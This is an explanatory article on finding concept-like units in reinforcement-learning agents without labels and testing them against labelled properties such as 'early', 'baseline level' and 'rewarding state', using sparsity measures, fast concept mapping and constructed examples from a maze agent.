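# Finding concept-like units in reinforcement-learning agents without labels, and testing them against labelled properties

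## What a concept-like unit in a trained agent is

A concept-like unit is an element inside a neural network whose activity lines up with something a person can name, such as "a door is in view" or "the game has only just begun". The networks here belong to reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. Although these agents are not trained specifically to form concepts, researchers who record their internal activity find elements that respond in only a few situations, and want to know what those situations have in common. The researchers first find the elements without saying in advance what they should stand for, then test them against properties that a person has written down.

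### An agent and its hidden layer

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) illustrates the basic terms with a game of five squares in a column. The agent is the program that moves. It starts on one of the three middle squares and goes up or down at each step, and the game ends when it enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square earns 1 point, and every other move earns nothing. The square the agent stands on is the state, the move is the action, the point is the reward, and one run from the starting square to an end square is an episode. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The best policy here is to go down from every middle square.

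Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward is still to come if they keep following their policy. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards from now on and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, the agent predicts the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the square just above the goal has a value of 1, the middle square 0.9 and the one above that 0.81. With γ = 0, only the square next to the goal would have a nonzero value. Learning to estimate value trains a network to distinguish states even when the agent takes the same action in them.

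A lookup table can hold the policy and value for five squares but not for every possible camera image, so agents that work from images compute both with a neural network. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) trained such an agent to move through the Obstacle Tower, a simulated three-dimensional maze of rooms, doors and keys. Each image consists of 84,672 numbers (168 by 168 pixels in three colours), which pass through a series of layers. A layer is a row of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple function to the sum (a common one turns every negative result into zero) and passes on a single number, its activation. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. The last hidden layer in this agent has 256 neurons, and the network computes both the action probabilities and the value estimate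 from their activations.

For one state, the layer produces a list of 256 numbers, which might begin 0, 0, 2.1, 0, 0.3, 0. Clay and colleagues count a neuron as active when the size of its activation exceeds that neuron's own average. By that definition, an average of 8 of the 256 neurons were active per image across 8,400 recorded images. This figure depends on the cut-off, which is the researcher's choice.

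An agent in a maze receives only what is in front of it, and as Murphy notes, the same view of a door can occur in many different places. So from here on, "state" means one recorded time step, together with whatever the agent had received by then.

### What "unsupervised" means here

Clay and colleagues trained their agent without the labels that people supply for an ordinary image classifier, such as whether each picture contains a door or a key. They also removed the maze's own rewards, leaving only a curiosity signal. A second network predicted the next state from the current state and the action, and inferred the action taken between two successive states. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of that network's errors, so staying in a familiar room produced little reward, while going through a door into a new one produced a lot.

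"Unsupervised" refers to this absence of concept labels, and is compatible with a reward or a curiosity signal. The condition applies both to the agent's training and to the method that picks out units afterwards. In the maze study, the training meets it but the method doesn't. To define "level door", a door that leads to the next floor, Clay and colleagues took five labelled images and looked for pairs of neurons that were active together in them. A fully unsupervised method has to propose its units without labels, which researchers use only afterwards to test whether a unit matches a property. One such method is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild recorded activations from a few active features at a time. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish concept detection, where the concept is an input specified beforehand, from concept discovery,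 where it is an output.

However, if the property under test is "a rewarding state", the reward signal has served as something close to a label for it throughout training. A unit that matches this property is therefore less surprising than one that matches a property that never affected reward.

### Localist, sparse and dense codes

Suppose the column is a hundred squares long, the agent may start anywhere, and its input includes a clock. The agent can then be far from the goal or near it, early or late in the episode, which gives four example situations. The table shows three ways six neurons could represent them, with 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

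| Situation | Localist | Sparse distributed | Dense distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, far from the goal | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Early, near the goal | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Late, far from the goal | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Late, near the goal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 |

In a localist code, each item has its own neuron or small set of neurons, which no other item shares. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) compares this to a keyboard with one key per character. The code is easy to read, but six neurons can represent at most six items, and what the agent learns about one item does not carry over to others. In a dense distributed code, about half the neurons are active for each item. Six neurons can then form up to 64 patterns, but a reader has to take the whole population into account. In a sparse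 distributed code, only a few neurons are active at a time, and items can share them. With two of six neurons active, there are 15 possible patterns.

The toy example is too small for two out of six to count as sparse. The 8 out of 256 in the maze agent is closer to what people mean by "sparse".

Foldiak and Endres also distinguish two senses of "sparse". It can mean that a small fraction of neurons is active in any one state, or that a given neuron is active in a small fraction of states. For neurons that are either on or off, the two fractions have the same average, but a single neuron can be far from it. The busiest neuron in the maze agent was active in 54.71% of the images, in a layer where about 3% of the neurons were active at a time. Anyone who searches a sparse layer for selective units has to check each unit separately.

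Another arrangement is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction across the neurons, and these directions overlap. The overlap makes one active feature look like a faint trace of others, which a network can tolerate as long as few features are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks. At 90% sparsity, five features fitted into two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon.

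Superposition is one reason why a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and why the unit worth finding may be a direction instead of a neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also respond to mixtures when the feature directions do not overlap but lie at an angle to the neurons.

### What makes a unit concept-like

A unit is concept-like when it is active across varied states that share a nameable property and inactive in other states. Neuron 1 in the sparse column is an example because it is active in both early situations, wherever the agent stands, and inactive in both late ones.

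A code can be sparse without having meaningful units. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, describes a hypothetical code that assigns each item a few neurons at random. This code could be as sparse as one whose neurons stand for meaningful features, and a reader could still use it to identify the item present. But no individual neuron would mean anything, and similar items would not get similar patterns of activity.

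Neuroscience has similar requirements. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, describe an idealised concept cell as selective (it reacts to only one concept) and invariant (it reacts to that concept however it is presented). Both properties are easy to misjudge with a poor set of test states. If every episode begins on the same square, a neuron that responds to that square will look like an "early" neuron, and only a different starting square will reveal the mistake. Földiák gives an example of the opposite mistake. Some cells in the visual cortex that seem to respond to faces may be responding to two roughly aligned bars, since most faces have eyebrows. A test set in which the only such bars are eyebrows would never reveal this.

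Whether a unit looks concept-like also depends on which properties the researcher lists. Neuron 1 in the localist column matches "early and far from the goal" perfectly but matches "early" poorly, because it misses half the early situations. If the researcher had listed only "early" and "near the goal", the neuron would have matched neither well. A unit that matches nothing on the list may respond to something the researcher did not think of, and Elhage and colleagues allow for features that people do not yet understand.

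A concept-like unit can be a single neuron, a group of neurons, or an SAE feature, which has a direction across many neurons. The extreme case is the grandmother neuron, which responds to only one concept and is the only neuron that represents it.

### Present, tracked, used

Saying that an agent "represents" a property can mean three different things. The information may be present, so that some readout could recover the property from a layer's activations. One unit may track the property, so that its activation alone separates states with the property from states without it. Or the agent may use the information, so that interfering with the information changes what the agent does or predicts.

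The dense column shows that a layer can contain information that no single neuron tracks. For the property "early", neuron 6 is active in only one of the two early situations, neuron 3 is active in both but also in a late one, and the other four neurons do no better. But the activations of neurons 1 and 3 plus twice the activation of neuron 6 add up to 2 or 3 in the early situations and 1 in the late ones. A linear probe, a classifier trained with labels to find sums of this kind, could read "early" from this layer without error.

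Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes the same point with a localist code, in which a layer has one neuron for each pairing of a colour and a shape. A probe will predict "red" perfectly well from this layer, although it would be odd to say the layer has a "red" feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, look back on the probing research of 2016 to 2019, which catalogued a great deal of information in networks' activations, and warn that drawing conclusions from such information still requires care.

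In the long column of squares, going down is the right move on every square at every time, so a neuron that perfectly tracks "early" may contribute nothing to the agent's actions. It may be there only because the clock was in the input. In that case, silencing it would not change the agent's path. If the game ends after eighty steps, however, an agent that is late and still far from the goal can expect no reward, so an accurate value estimate has to depend on the clock even though the best action does not. Researchers who claim that an agent uses some information should therefore specify whether it uses it to choose actions, to estimate value, or for something else.

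An agent can also use a property without having a unit that tracks it. A later layer could compute the weighted sum directly from the dense column, and the agent would then rely on "early" even though no single neuron represents it. Failing to find a matching neuron is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the property. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar scale, where a successful probe supports a claim near the bottom and a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and showing that behaviour changes.

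### The steps of a study

The work runs in this order, and the labels from step 2 must stay out of step 3.

1. Record. Run the trained agent for many episodes and save a hidden layer's activations at every step, along with enough about the game to reconstruct what was going on.
2. Label. Write down the properties and mark each recorded state yes or no for each of them.
3. Find units, using the activations alone.
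4. Score every pairing of a unit with a property. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive states correctly marked and the share of negative states correctly marked, with 0.5 as chance. A high score on states that played no part in choosing the unit is evidence of tracking.
5. Compare the units with single neurons from the same layer and with linear probes. The probes give an idea of how much information is present for a linear readout to find.
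6. Intervene. Switch a unit off or fix its value, which researchers call ablation, and measure what changes in the agent's actions or value estimate. Claims about use depend on this step.

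## Recording the agent and labelling its states

Recording and labelling produce a table with one row per time step. A missing column is hard to add later, because an agent that acts partly at random will not repeat the same episodes.

### What to save, and from which layer

Recording starts after training, with the agent's weights frozen so that each neuron computes the same function in every episode. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts shapes into buckets and has to work out which of two hidden rules applies from which moves are accepted or rejected. They froze the agent's weights, then saved its hidden activations and its score for each possible action.

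| Save at every step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Activations of the chosen layer, as raw numbers | The cut-off for "active" can then wait |
| Everything the agent received, including inputs other than the image | Shows whether it had a clock |
| The action, and whether the agent or a random process chose it | Separates the agent's own behaviour from added noise |
| The task reward, and any exploration bonus in its own column | They mark different states |
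| The value estimate | Needed for later tests of use |
| Step number, episode identifier and starting position | Needed for "early" and for splitting the data |
| The game's internal variables | Most labels come from them |

In the notation of *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), the agent receives state Sₜ, takes action Aₜ, and then gets reward Rₜ₊₁ together with the next state. A recording program can store that reward in row t or row t + 1, and the choice shifts every reward label by one step.

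Researchers usually record the last hidden layer of a small network. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose it because the output layer already has a fixed meaning, the predicted return of each action. Large robot-control networks have dozens of layers, and none is an obvious choice. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, recorded a layer near the middle. For one of their robot policies, they tried three of the 36 layers and reported the one in which they could name the most concepts. A layer chosen by its results needs to be scored on episodes that weren't used to choose it.

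The recorded layer also limits which properties a search can find. The maze agent of Clay and colleagues receives eight numbers besides the image, including the time left and its current floor, but the 256 neurons they examined encode only the image. A search of those neurons for an "early" unit could fail even though the agent receives the time left.

### Which states the agent visits

A trained agent's behaviour determines which states end up in the table. Clay and colleagues had to leave out "puzzle piece" because their agent never got far enough up the tower to reach the puzzles. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has many squares that a trained agent never steps on or pushes a box off. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore reports a score averaged over the classes, since a probe could have scored well on plain accuracy by always predicting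 "never". The effect can also be smaller. Tan and colleagues point out that their agent may tend to clear one shape before another, which changes how often each shape's states appear.

One remedy is to record a different policy. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, collected one set of game frames from an agent that acted at random and another from a trained agent that took a random action 20% of the time. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) uses only random agents, based on that earlier work. But both studies test image encoders that do not choose the actions. Random play is a poor substitute for studying an agent's own units, because it produces many situations the agent would never get into and few that take skill to reach.

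Changing the starting conditions interferes less with the agent, because every action is still its own. One policy that Ahmed and colleagues tested in simulation failed too rarely for them to study its failures, so they moved the objects by up to 13 centimetres and turned them by up to 45 degrees, and 30% of attempts then failed. It is sensible to take the main recording from the unaltered agent and add a second one with altered starts, marked as such, for properties that would otherwise be too rare to test.

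### Early in the episode

Jiang and colleagues define a basic concept as a function that returns 1 when a state variable lies within a given interval and 0 otherwise. In a moon-landing game, for example, "low altitude" is a height between 0 and 0.52. They derive the thresholds automatically from the agent's value estimates, whereas here a person specifies them.

The label "early" can cover a fixed number of steps or a share of the episode. The two definitions agree when all episodes are equally long, since the first ten steps of fifty are also the first 20%. But in an episode that ends after 15 steps, step 8 is early under the ten-step definition even though it is past the halfway point. A fixed count is the safer default because a share depends on when the episode will end, which the agent may have no way of knowing at step 8.

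Unequal episode lengths also cause problems for a fixed count. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by a robot policy at ten household tasks. Successful attempts ended when the task was done, while failed ones continued to the 520-step limit, so nearly all the late steps came from failures. With data like these, a unit that is active only late in the episode may be responding to signs of failure, such as a dropped pot.

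Before testing for "early", a researcher should ask how the agent could tell the time. Pardo and colleagues compared agents that received the remaining time as an extra input with agents that did not. An agent with neither this input nor memory cannot distinguish two states that differ only in the time left. On a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps, the value estimate of the agent with the time input fell as time ran out, while the other agent's estimate stayed flat.

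An agent can get information about time without a clock as an explicit input. The boxing game in Anand and colleagues' collection shows the time remaining on screen. In Pac-Man, the number of bricks still to eat provides roughly the same information, and *Graying the black box* (2016) reports that groups of similar activations in a trained agent divide by that number. An agent with memory can also keep time internally. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to watch an interval and then wait for the same length of time. In the agent with memory, overall activity rose during the interval and fell back during the wait. The memoryless agent also learned the task, though less accurately, by moving its gaze along a fixed path so that its gaze position indicated how much time had passed. A unit that looks like a timer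 in such an agent may be responding to gaze position.

Internal clocks take several forms. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports that in one agent with memory, 21.0% of the units were active at a particular moment of a delay, and 61.8% rose or fell steadily throughout it. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports oscillating activations instead. A steadily falling unit will match "first ten steps" and "first twelve steps" about equally well, so a good match with the first does not show that the agent treats step ten differently from nearby steps.

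### A quantity at its baseline level

"Baseline level" is ambiguous. It can mean that a quantity in the task is at its resting value, such as no keys in hand or a full oxygen tank. In a game with floors, a reader might take it to mean the lowest floor. In reinforcement learning, "baseline" is also the term for the expected return that training subtracts from the actual return to judge whether an action did better than usual. The critic, the part of the network that estimates value, supplies this baseline, and Deverett and colleagues call the critic the baseline network.

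From here on, "baseline level" means a task quantity at its resting value. An agent on the ninth floor with no keys, in front of a large reward, is at baseline only in this sense. A claim that a unit "tracks baseline level" is therefore meaningless without a rule that names the quantity, its resting value and a tolerance. The tolerance is zero for a count of keys, but might be 2% of a full tank for a fuel gauge that flickers.

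### Rewarding states

"A rewarding state" could be one where the agent's action earns a reward immediately, one where a reward follows within k steps, or one with a high estimated value. In the column of five squares, these definitions pick out different sets of squares. With a discount of 0.9 and the best policy, the agent earns a reward on its next move only from the square just above the goal. It earns one within two moves from two squares, and all three middle squares have a value above 0.8.

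A state with no immediate reward can also have a higher value than a state with one. A state in which the agent collects the last point of the game has an immediate reward and a value of 1. A state one move before three consecutive rewards of 1 has no immediate reward, but its value is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4.

How a game distributes rewards changes the labels even when behaviour stays the same. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used a task in which the agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order. One version gives a small reward for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end. A perfect episode therefore has ten states with an immediate reward in the first version and one in the second.

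Exploration bonuses also complicate labelling. The maze normally gives 1 point for a new level or a key and 0.1 for passing an ordinary door. A label based on these points would still describe a valid property of the state for Clay and colleagues' curiosity-driven agent, but training did not directly reinforce that property.

High estimated value is the least suitable candidate rule for a label, because the network calculates the estimate partly from the activations of the units in the last hidden layer. A unit in that layer that matches the label is therefore matching something its own activation helped to produce. To label states by long-term prospects, researchers can instead use the return that the agent went on to collect, which is in the recording.

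### A constructed example

The example used from here on is constructed, and no agent produced its numbers. Imagine a small maze in which an agent picks up keys and earns 1 point whenever it opens a door, which uses up the key. The agent carries at most one key at a time. There are 200 episodes of exactly 50 steps, which makes 10,000 states. The three rules are:

- Early: the step number is 10 or less. This holds in 2,000 states.
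- Baseline level: the agent is carrying no key. This holds in 6,000 states, including all the early ones, because no key lies within ten steps of the start.
- Rewarding: the action taken in this state opens a door. This holds in 500 states.

The prevalence of a property is the share of states in which it holds, here 20%, 60% and 5%. If the third rule had been "opens a door now or within the next four steps", it could have covered up to 2,500 states.

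The properties also overlap, and a study should report by how much:

| | No key (baseline) | Key in hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Later, no reward | 4,000 | 3,500 | 7,500 |
| Later, rewarding | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The agent has no key in any of the 2,000 early states. If being early and having no key were unrelated, only 1,200 early states (20% of the 6,000 states without a key) would lack one. A unit that responds only to the absence of a key will therefore be active in every early state and half of the later ones, so it will score above chance for "early" without tracking time. A simple check is to test whether the unit still separates the 2,000 early states from the rest when only the 6,000 states without a key are included.

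However, no check can fill the empty cell in the top row, because the agent never holds a key in any recorded early state. A unit for "early" and a unit for "early and without a key" therefore behave identically on this data. Only new episodes in which the agent starts with a key could distinguish them.

Overlaps like this occur in real agents. Tan and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the start of an episode when their agent puts a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. They interpret this activity as the agent trying out one of the two rules. Judging by those states alone, the labels "early" and "circle into bucket 1" would fit the unit just as well. The Pac-Man activations in *Graying the black box* also divide by both value estimate and bricks left.

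### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to get come from the program that runs the game. They are exact and take no extra work for each state. An Atari 2600 game keeps its whole state in 128 bytes of memory, and Anand and colleagues used annotated source code to find which byte holds which variable. They identified 308 variables across 22 games, including clocks, lives and the oxygen meter in the submarine game Seaquest.

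But the values in memory do not always match the screen. *OCAtari* (2023) notes that some games shift an object's position when they draw it, and that a separate indicator may be needed to tell whether an object has been destroyed. A label read straight from memory can therefore mark an object that the agent cannot see. Anand and colleagues dropped variables that hardly varied. This makes sense for comparing image encoders, but it would remove some of the rare properties that sparse units might match.

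People have to label whatever the program does not store. For the maze, software labelled the images and a person cross-checked the results, as Clay (2020) describes in *Data from Neural Network Training in the Obstacle Tower Environment*. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues derived labels from the arm's movements, sensors in the hand and the outlines of objects in the camera image. They left a label unknown where a measurement error could have flipped it, which is better than guessing, provided that the study reports how many states it lost this way. A human check of 30 demonstrations found no wrong labels. Annotators should work without seeing the activations, or a unit's behaviour may influence the labels used to test it.

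Labels can also come from events in the agent's motion, such as the moments when a robot arm changes course. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) extract these events from the arm's path alone, so the labels are independent of the units under test. The method misses events that don't change the path, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

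### Fixing the labels and splitting the episodes

All labelling rules should be final before anyone looks at a unit. With hundreds of units and a cut-off for "early" that could be anything from 5 to 15, some combination of unit and cut-off is bound to match well by chance. Ahmed and colleagues settled their list of concepts before examining any activations. A researcher who wants to try several cut-offs can list them in advance and report every result.

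The episodes then need to be split into three sets, one for finding units, one for matching units to properties, and one for the final score. Each episode has to stay whole because neighbouring steps are nearly the same state. If a random 20% of the states in 50-step episodes were held out instead, about 95% of them would have an immediate neighbour in the other 80%, and a unit that responds only to details of one episode would appear to generalise. Rogers and colleagues avoided this by holding out 95 complete attempts. In the constructed example, all 200 episodes belong to the final scoring set, and the units come from other episodes of the same game.

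Separate episodes can still be identical. In a game without randomness, an agent that always picks its top-rated action will produce the same episode every time it starts from the same position. Anand and colleagues made sure no frame appeared in both their training and test sets. Ahmed and colleagues went further with one policy, testing it from eight starting positions they had not used before and on a task new to their method.

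Even with a clean split, 10,000 states from 200 episodes provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent observations. Most of a unit's correct answers could come from one odd episode where the agent got stuck beside a door. Ahmed and colleagues therefore accept a name for a unit only if the unit is active at least 50 times in the held-out data, in at least five episodes, with no more than half of those activations from any one episode.

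## Sparse units that appear in the agent's own network

The agent's own neurons are the easiest units to test because they need no further training. They help only if some happen to be selective, and ordinary training doesn't penalize neurons that are active most of the time. Clay and colleagues' maze agent still developed a very sparse code.

### Two agents in one maze

The maze work began with *Learning sparse and meaningful representations through embodiment* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021), which used an agent trained on the game's own rewards to study how meaningful representations could arise with little supervision. The project's web page, *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, describes the game and this agent's activations. On each floor, the agent has to reach a door to the floor above, and it can collect blue spheres for more time. From level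 5, some doors need a key, and from level 10, the agent has to push boxes onto marked areas. The agent reached level 8 on average.

One neuron on that page resembles a unit for "a rewarding state". Its activation correlated more strongly with the value estimate than that of any other image-processing neuron, and it spiked when the agent went through a level door or collected another reward. Many of the images that activated it contained doors and spheres. Those images fit "level door or sphere in view" and "reward is near" equally well, since the agent had earned points for both objects throughout training. The correlation is also partly built in, as with any label based on estimated value.

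By October 2020, Clay was working on a second agent. She was looking for the smallest set of neurons whose joint activity could represent an object, according to *Viviane Clay on Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (2020), a summary of a talk at Numenta, a company that studies brain-inspired computing. This work became fast concept mapping, which Clay and colleagues published in February 2021.

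The second agent received only the curiosity reward. A door is relevant to this agent because it leads to an unfamiliar room, even though going through it earns no points. This makes a match with "door" more interesting here than in the first agent.

Clay and colleagues found that an average image activated about eight neurons, or 3.15% of the layer. Over the whole recording, 91% of the neurons (about 233) were active at least once. The neurons that stayed silent therefore explain little of the low average, and excluding them raises it only to about 3.5%.

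### What counts as active

The rule behind these figures compares the size of each activation with the neuron's own average, so it also works for networks with smooth activation functions. These functions almost never output exactly zero, so a cut-off at zero would count nearly every neuron as active in every state. The rule also adjusts for scale, so it treats a neuron that ranges from 0 to 0.1 the same way as one that ranges from 0 to 100.

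But the rule detects peaks, and a neuron can have peaks without ever being silent. The table shows four constructed neurons, each recorded in 100 states.

| Activation over 100 states | Above own average | Above zero | Lifetime sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in five states, 0 in the rest | 5% | 5% | 0.96 |
| 10 in five states, 1 in the rest | 5% | 100% | 0.65 |
| 20 in five states, 1 in 45, 0 in 50 | 5% | 50% | 0.91 |
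| 1 in every state | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The first three neurons are equally sparse by the own-average rule, although one of them is never off. The last neuron never counts as active. If the average is taken over the same images, any neuron whose activation varies must exceed its own average at some point, so the 9% of neurons that were never active in the maze recording must have had a constant activation, most likely zero.

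The last column uses a measure without a cut-off, which Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, took from neuroscience. If r is a neuron's response to each of n images, its lifetime sparsity is

s = [1 − (Σr)² / (n Σr²)] / (1 − 1/n).

The result is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every image and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. This score separates the first two neurons in the table, which the own-average rule cannot do.

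Other studies use cut-offs to decide whether a neuron does anything at all. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) divide a neuron's average activation by the average for its layer, and call the neuron dormant if the result is at or below a threshold such as 0.1. Removing dormant neurons before searching for concept-like units is risky. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.8 in every rewarding state of the constructed maze and 0 elsewhere. Rewarding states make up 5% of the recording, so the neuron's average is 0.04. In a layer with an average of 0.5, its score is 0.08, so the filter would discard it even though it matches the rewarding states perfectly.

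A neuron can also lose its ability to learn without having low activity. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) reports that in a newer type of network, which rescales the activations within each layer, the score of Sokar and colleagues does not reliably identify such neurons.

Two measures meant to capture sparsity within a state may disagree. *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared the share of neurons active for each input with the overlap between the sets of neurons active for two different inputs, and found no clear relationship. A layer could use the same few neurons for every state, which would make it sparse but useless for telling states apart. It is therefore worth reporting the share of neurons active per state, the share of states in which each neuron is active, and how both change under a second cut-off for counting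 a neuron as active.

### From five labelled images to a concept

Eight active neurons per image suggest that a small group of neurons might be enough to identify a concept. Fast concept mapping looks for such a group in five steps:

1. Take five images that a person has labelled as showing the concept, and mark the active neurons in each.
2. For every pair of neurons, measure how strongly the two are active together across the five images.
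3. Keep the ten strongest pairs as the definition of the concept.
4. In a new image, check which of the ten pairs are active and add up their evidence.
5. Report the concept if the evidence exceeds 20%.

The agent learns its code without concept labels, but the read-out needs these five. The procedure does not train or change the network.

Clay and colleagues give an example in which six of the ten pairs are active and the evidence is 0.66. The numbers below are constructed to give the same result, using a simple count as the strength of a pair. Five neurons, A to E, respond as follows to five images of a level door:

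| Image | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Five neurons form ten pairs. A, B and C are active together in four images, so the pairs AB, AC and BC each have a strength of 4. AD, BD, CD, AE, BE and CE each have a strength of 3, and DE has a strength of 2, which brings the total to 32. If no other two neurons in the layer are active together more than once, these ten pairs are the definition.

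Suppose a new image activates A, B, C and D but not E. The six active pairs have a combined strength of 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 21, so the evidence is 21/32, or 0.66. This is well above the threshold, and the method reports a door. If the image activated only A, B and E, the evidence would be 10/32, or 0.31, and the method would still report a door. With only A and E active, the evidence would be 3/32, or 0.09, and the method would report nothing.

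In this example, any three of the five neurons are enough, so the method tolerates a door seen from an unusual angle, as in image 5, as long as later images activate a few of the same neurons. But ten pairs can involve as many as twenty different neurons, and the same threshold would then require a different combination. The number of neurons in a definition is therefore worth reporting along with the number of pairs.

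Using pairs of neurons helps prevent false alarms in a sparse layer. If two neurons were each independently active in 3.15% of images, both would be active in only 0.1%, or about 8 of the 8,400. However, the busiest neuron is active in 55% of all images, so it will usually be active in two or three of any five examples and could enter the definition of an unrelated concept. Comparing each pair's joint activity with the level predicted by the two neurons' individual rates would reduce this risk.

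### Tests on six concepts

Clay and colleagues tested definitions of six concepts, each on 250 images that showed the concept and 250 that did not. The two classes are the same size, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. If the 500 images were independent, random guessing would score between roughly 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. The range would be wider if some images came from the same episode.

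They applied the same read-out to three other kinds of code. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild images, without labels or actions. A supervised classifier learns from the concept labels that the agent never received. Random codes provide a lower baseline. In the earlier maze study, the autoencoder and the classifier learned from images that the trained agent had collected, as Clay explains in the description of the data. This is sensible, since a network that had seen different rooms might have a different code for that reason alone. But the autoencoder therefore benefits from the agent's exploration too, so the comparison isolates the training objective and provides little evidence about the value of exploring.

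The read-out could identify objects from a single labelled image, which Clay and colleagues take as evidence of the quality of the agent's code. With one image, a count like the one above would give about 28 pairs the same value of 1, so the strength of a pair would also have to depend on the size of the activations.

The method failed on keys and key doors, most likely because the agent had too little experience of them. Both appear only from level 5, and an agent that has to climb the tower sees far more of the ordinary doors below. The curiosity-driven agent also had no points to gain from a key. A list of properties based on a game's rules may therefore include objects that mattered very little in the agent's training. Counting how often each property held during training would help distinguish a concept the agent had little chance to learn from one it met often but did not represent.

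In an appendix, Clay and colleagues compared single neurons, pairs and triplets. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 possible pairs and about 2.8 million triplets. An image with eight active neurons contains 28 active pairs and 56 active triplets. Larger groups are more specific but less likely to recur when the view changes. With millions of candidates and only five images, some triplets will also recur by chance. Single neurons are less specific. If a neuron responds to both doors and spheres, its activity alone doesn't distinguish them.

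The appendix also describes tests with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that fits the boundary with the widest gap between labelled positive and negative examples. It can weight every neuron separately but, unlike fast concept mapping, needs negative examples as well as positive ones. Running both methods on the same layer helps locate a failure. If the support vector machine can detect keys and the ten pairs cannot, the layer contains the information but the ten-pair definition fails to capture it.

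Further tests varied the agent's reward. If only curiosity produced a sparse code, we would learn little from it about ordinary agents. The earlier maze agent suggests that curiosity isn't required, since it trained on the game's points and also developed a sparse code.

### Why reinforcement learning might produce sparse codes

Lindsay and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training methods, using a virtual rodent that crawls out of a valley, jumps over gaps, searches a maze and taps an orb twice. They trained other networks with the same architecture as the image-processing part of the rodent's network, using images from the rodent's exploration. Four types of these networks learned with labels to predict the reward, the task, the animal's orientation, or all three. Another three types learned without labels, either by rebuilding the image or by judging whether two images were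 consecutive.

Across 2,048 test images, the reinforcement-trained network had the sparsest neurons, especially in the last two of the four recorded layers. Its activity also varied in more independent ways. In its last layer, 22 principal components (directions that capture as much of the variation as possible) accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with an average of between 1 and 7 for the supervised networks and between 5 and 11 for the unsupervised ones. The first maze agent was similar to the rodent, with 20 components accounting for 85.57% of the variance.

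Lindsay and colleagues suggest that sparse activity may be a way to tell visual states apart. Most pairs of images produced almost unrelated patterns of activity in the rodent's network, while many of the same images produced similar patterns in a network trained to recognise the task. Unlike an agent that has to act over long periods, a network trained only to identify which of four tasks is under way can ignore nearly everything else in the image.

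Their evidence has two weak points. They had only one reinforcement-trained network, against three copies of every other type. That network also helped produce a 38-dimensional action, whereas the reward predictor had a single output, so the richer code might result from the larger output. To check, they trained networks to copy the rodent's actions from labelled examples. Networks given only images did badly, and a network that also received information about the body learned to ignore the images. The check therefore could not show what a supervised visual code for actions would look like, but it does suggest that the rodent uses vision mainly for longer-term goals.

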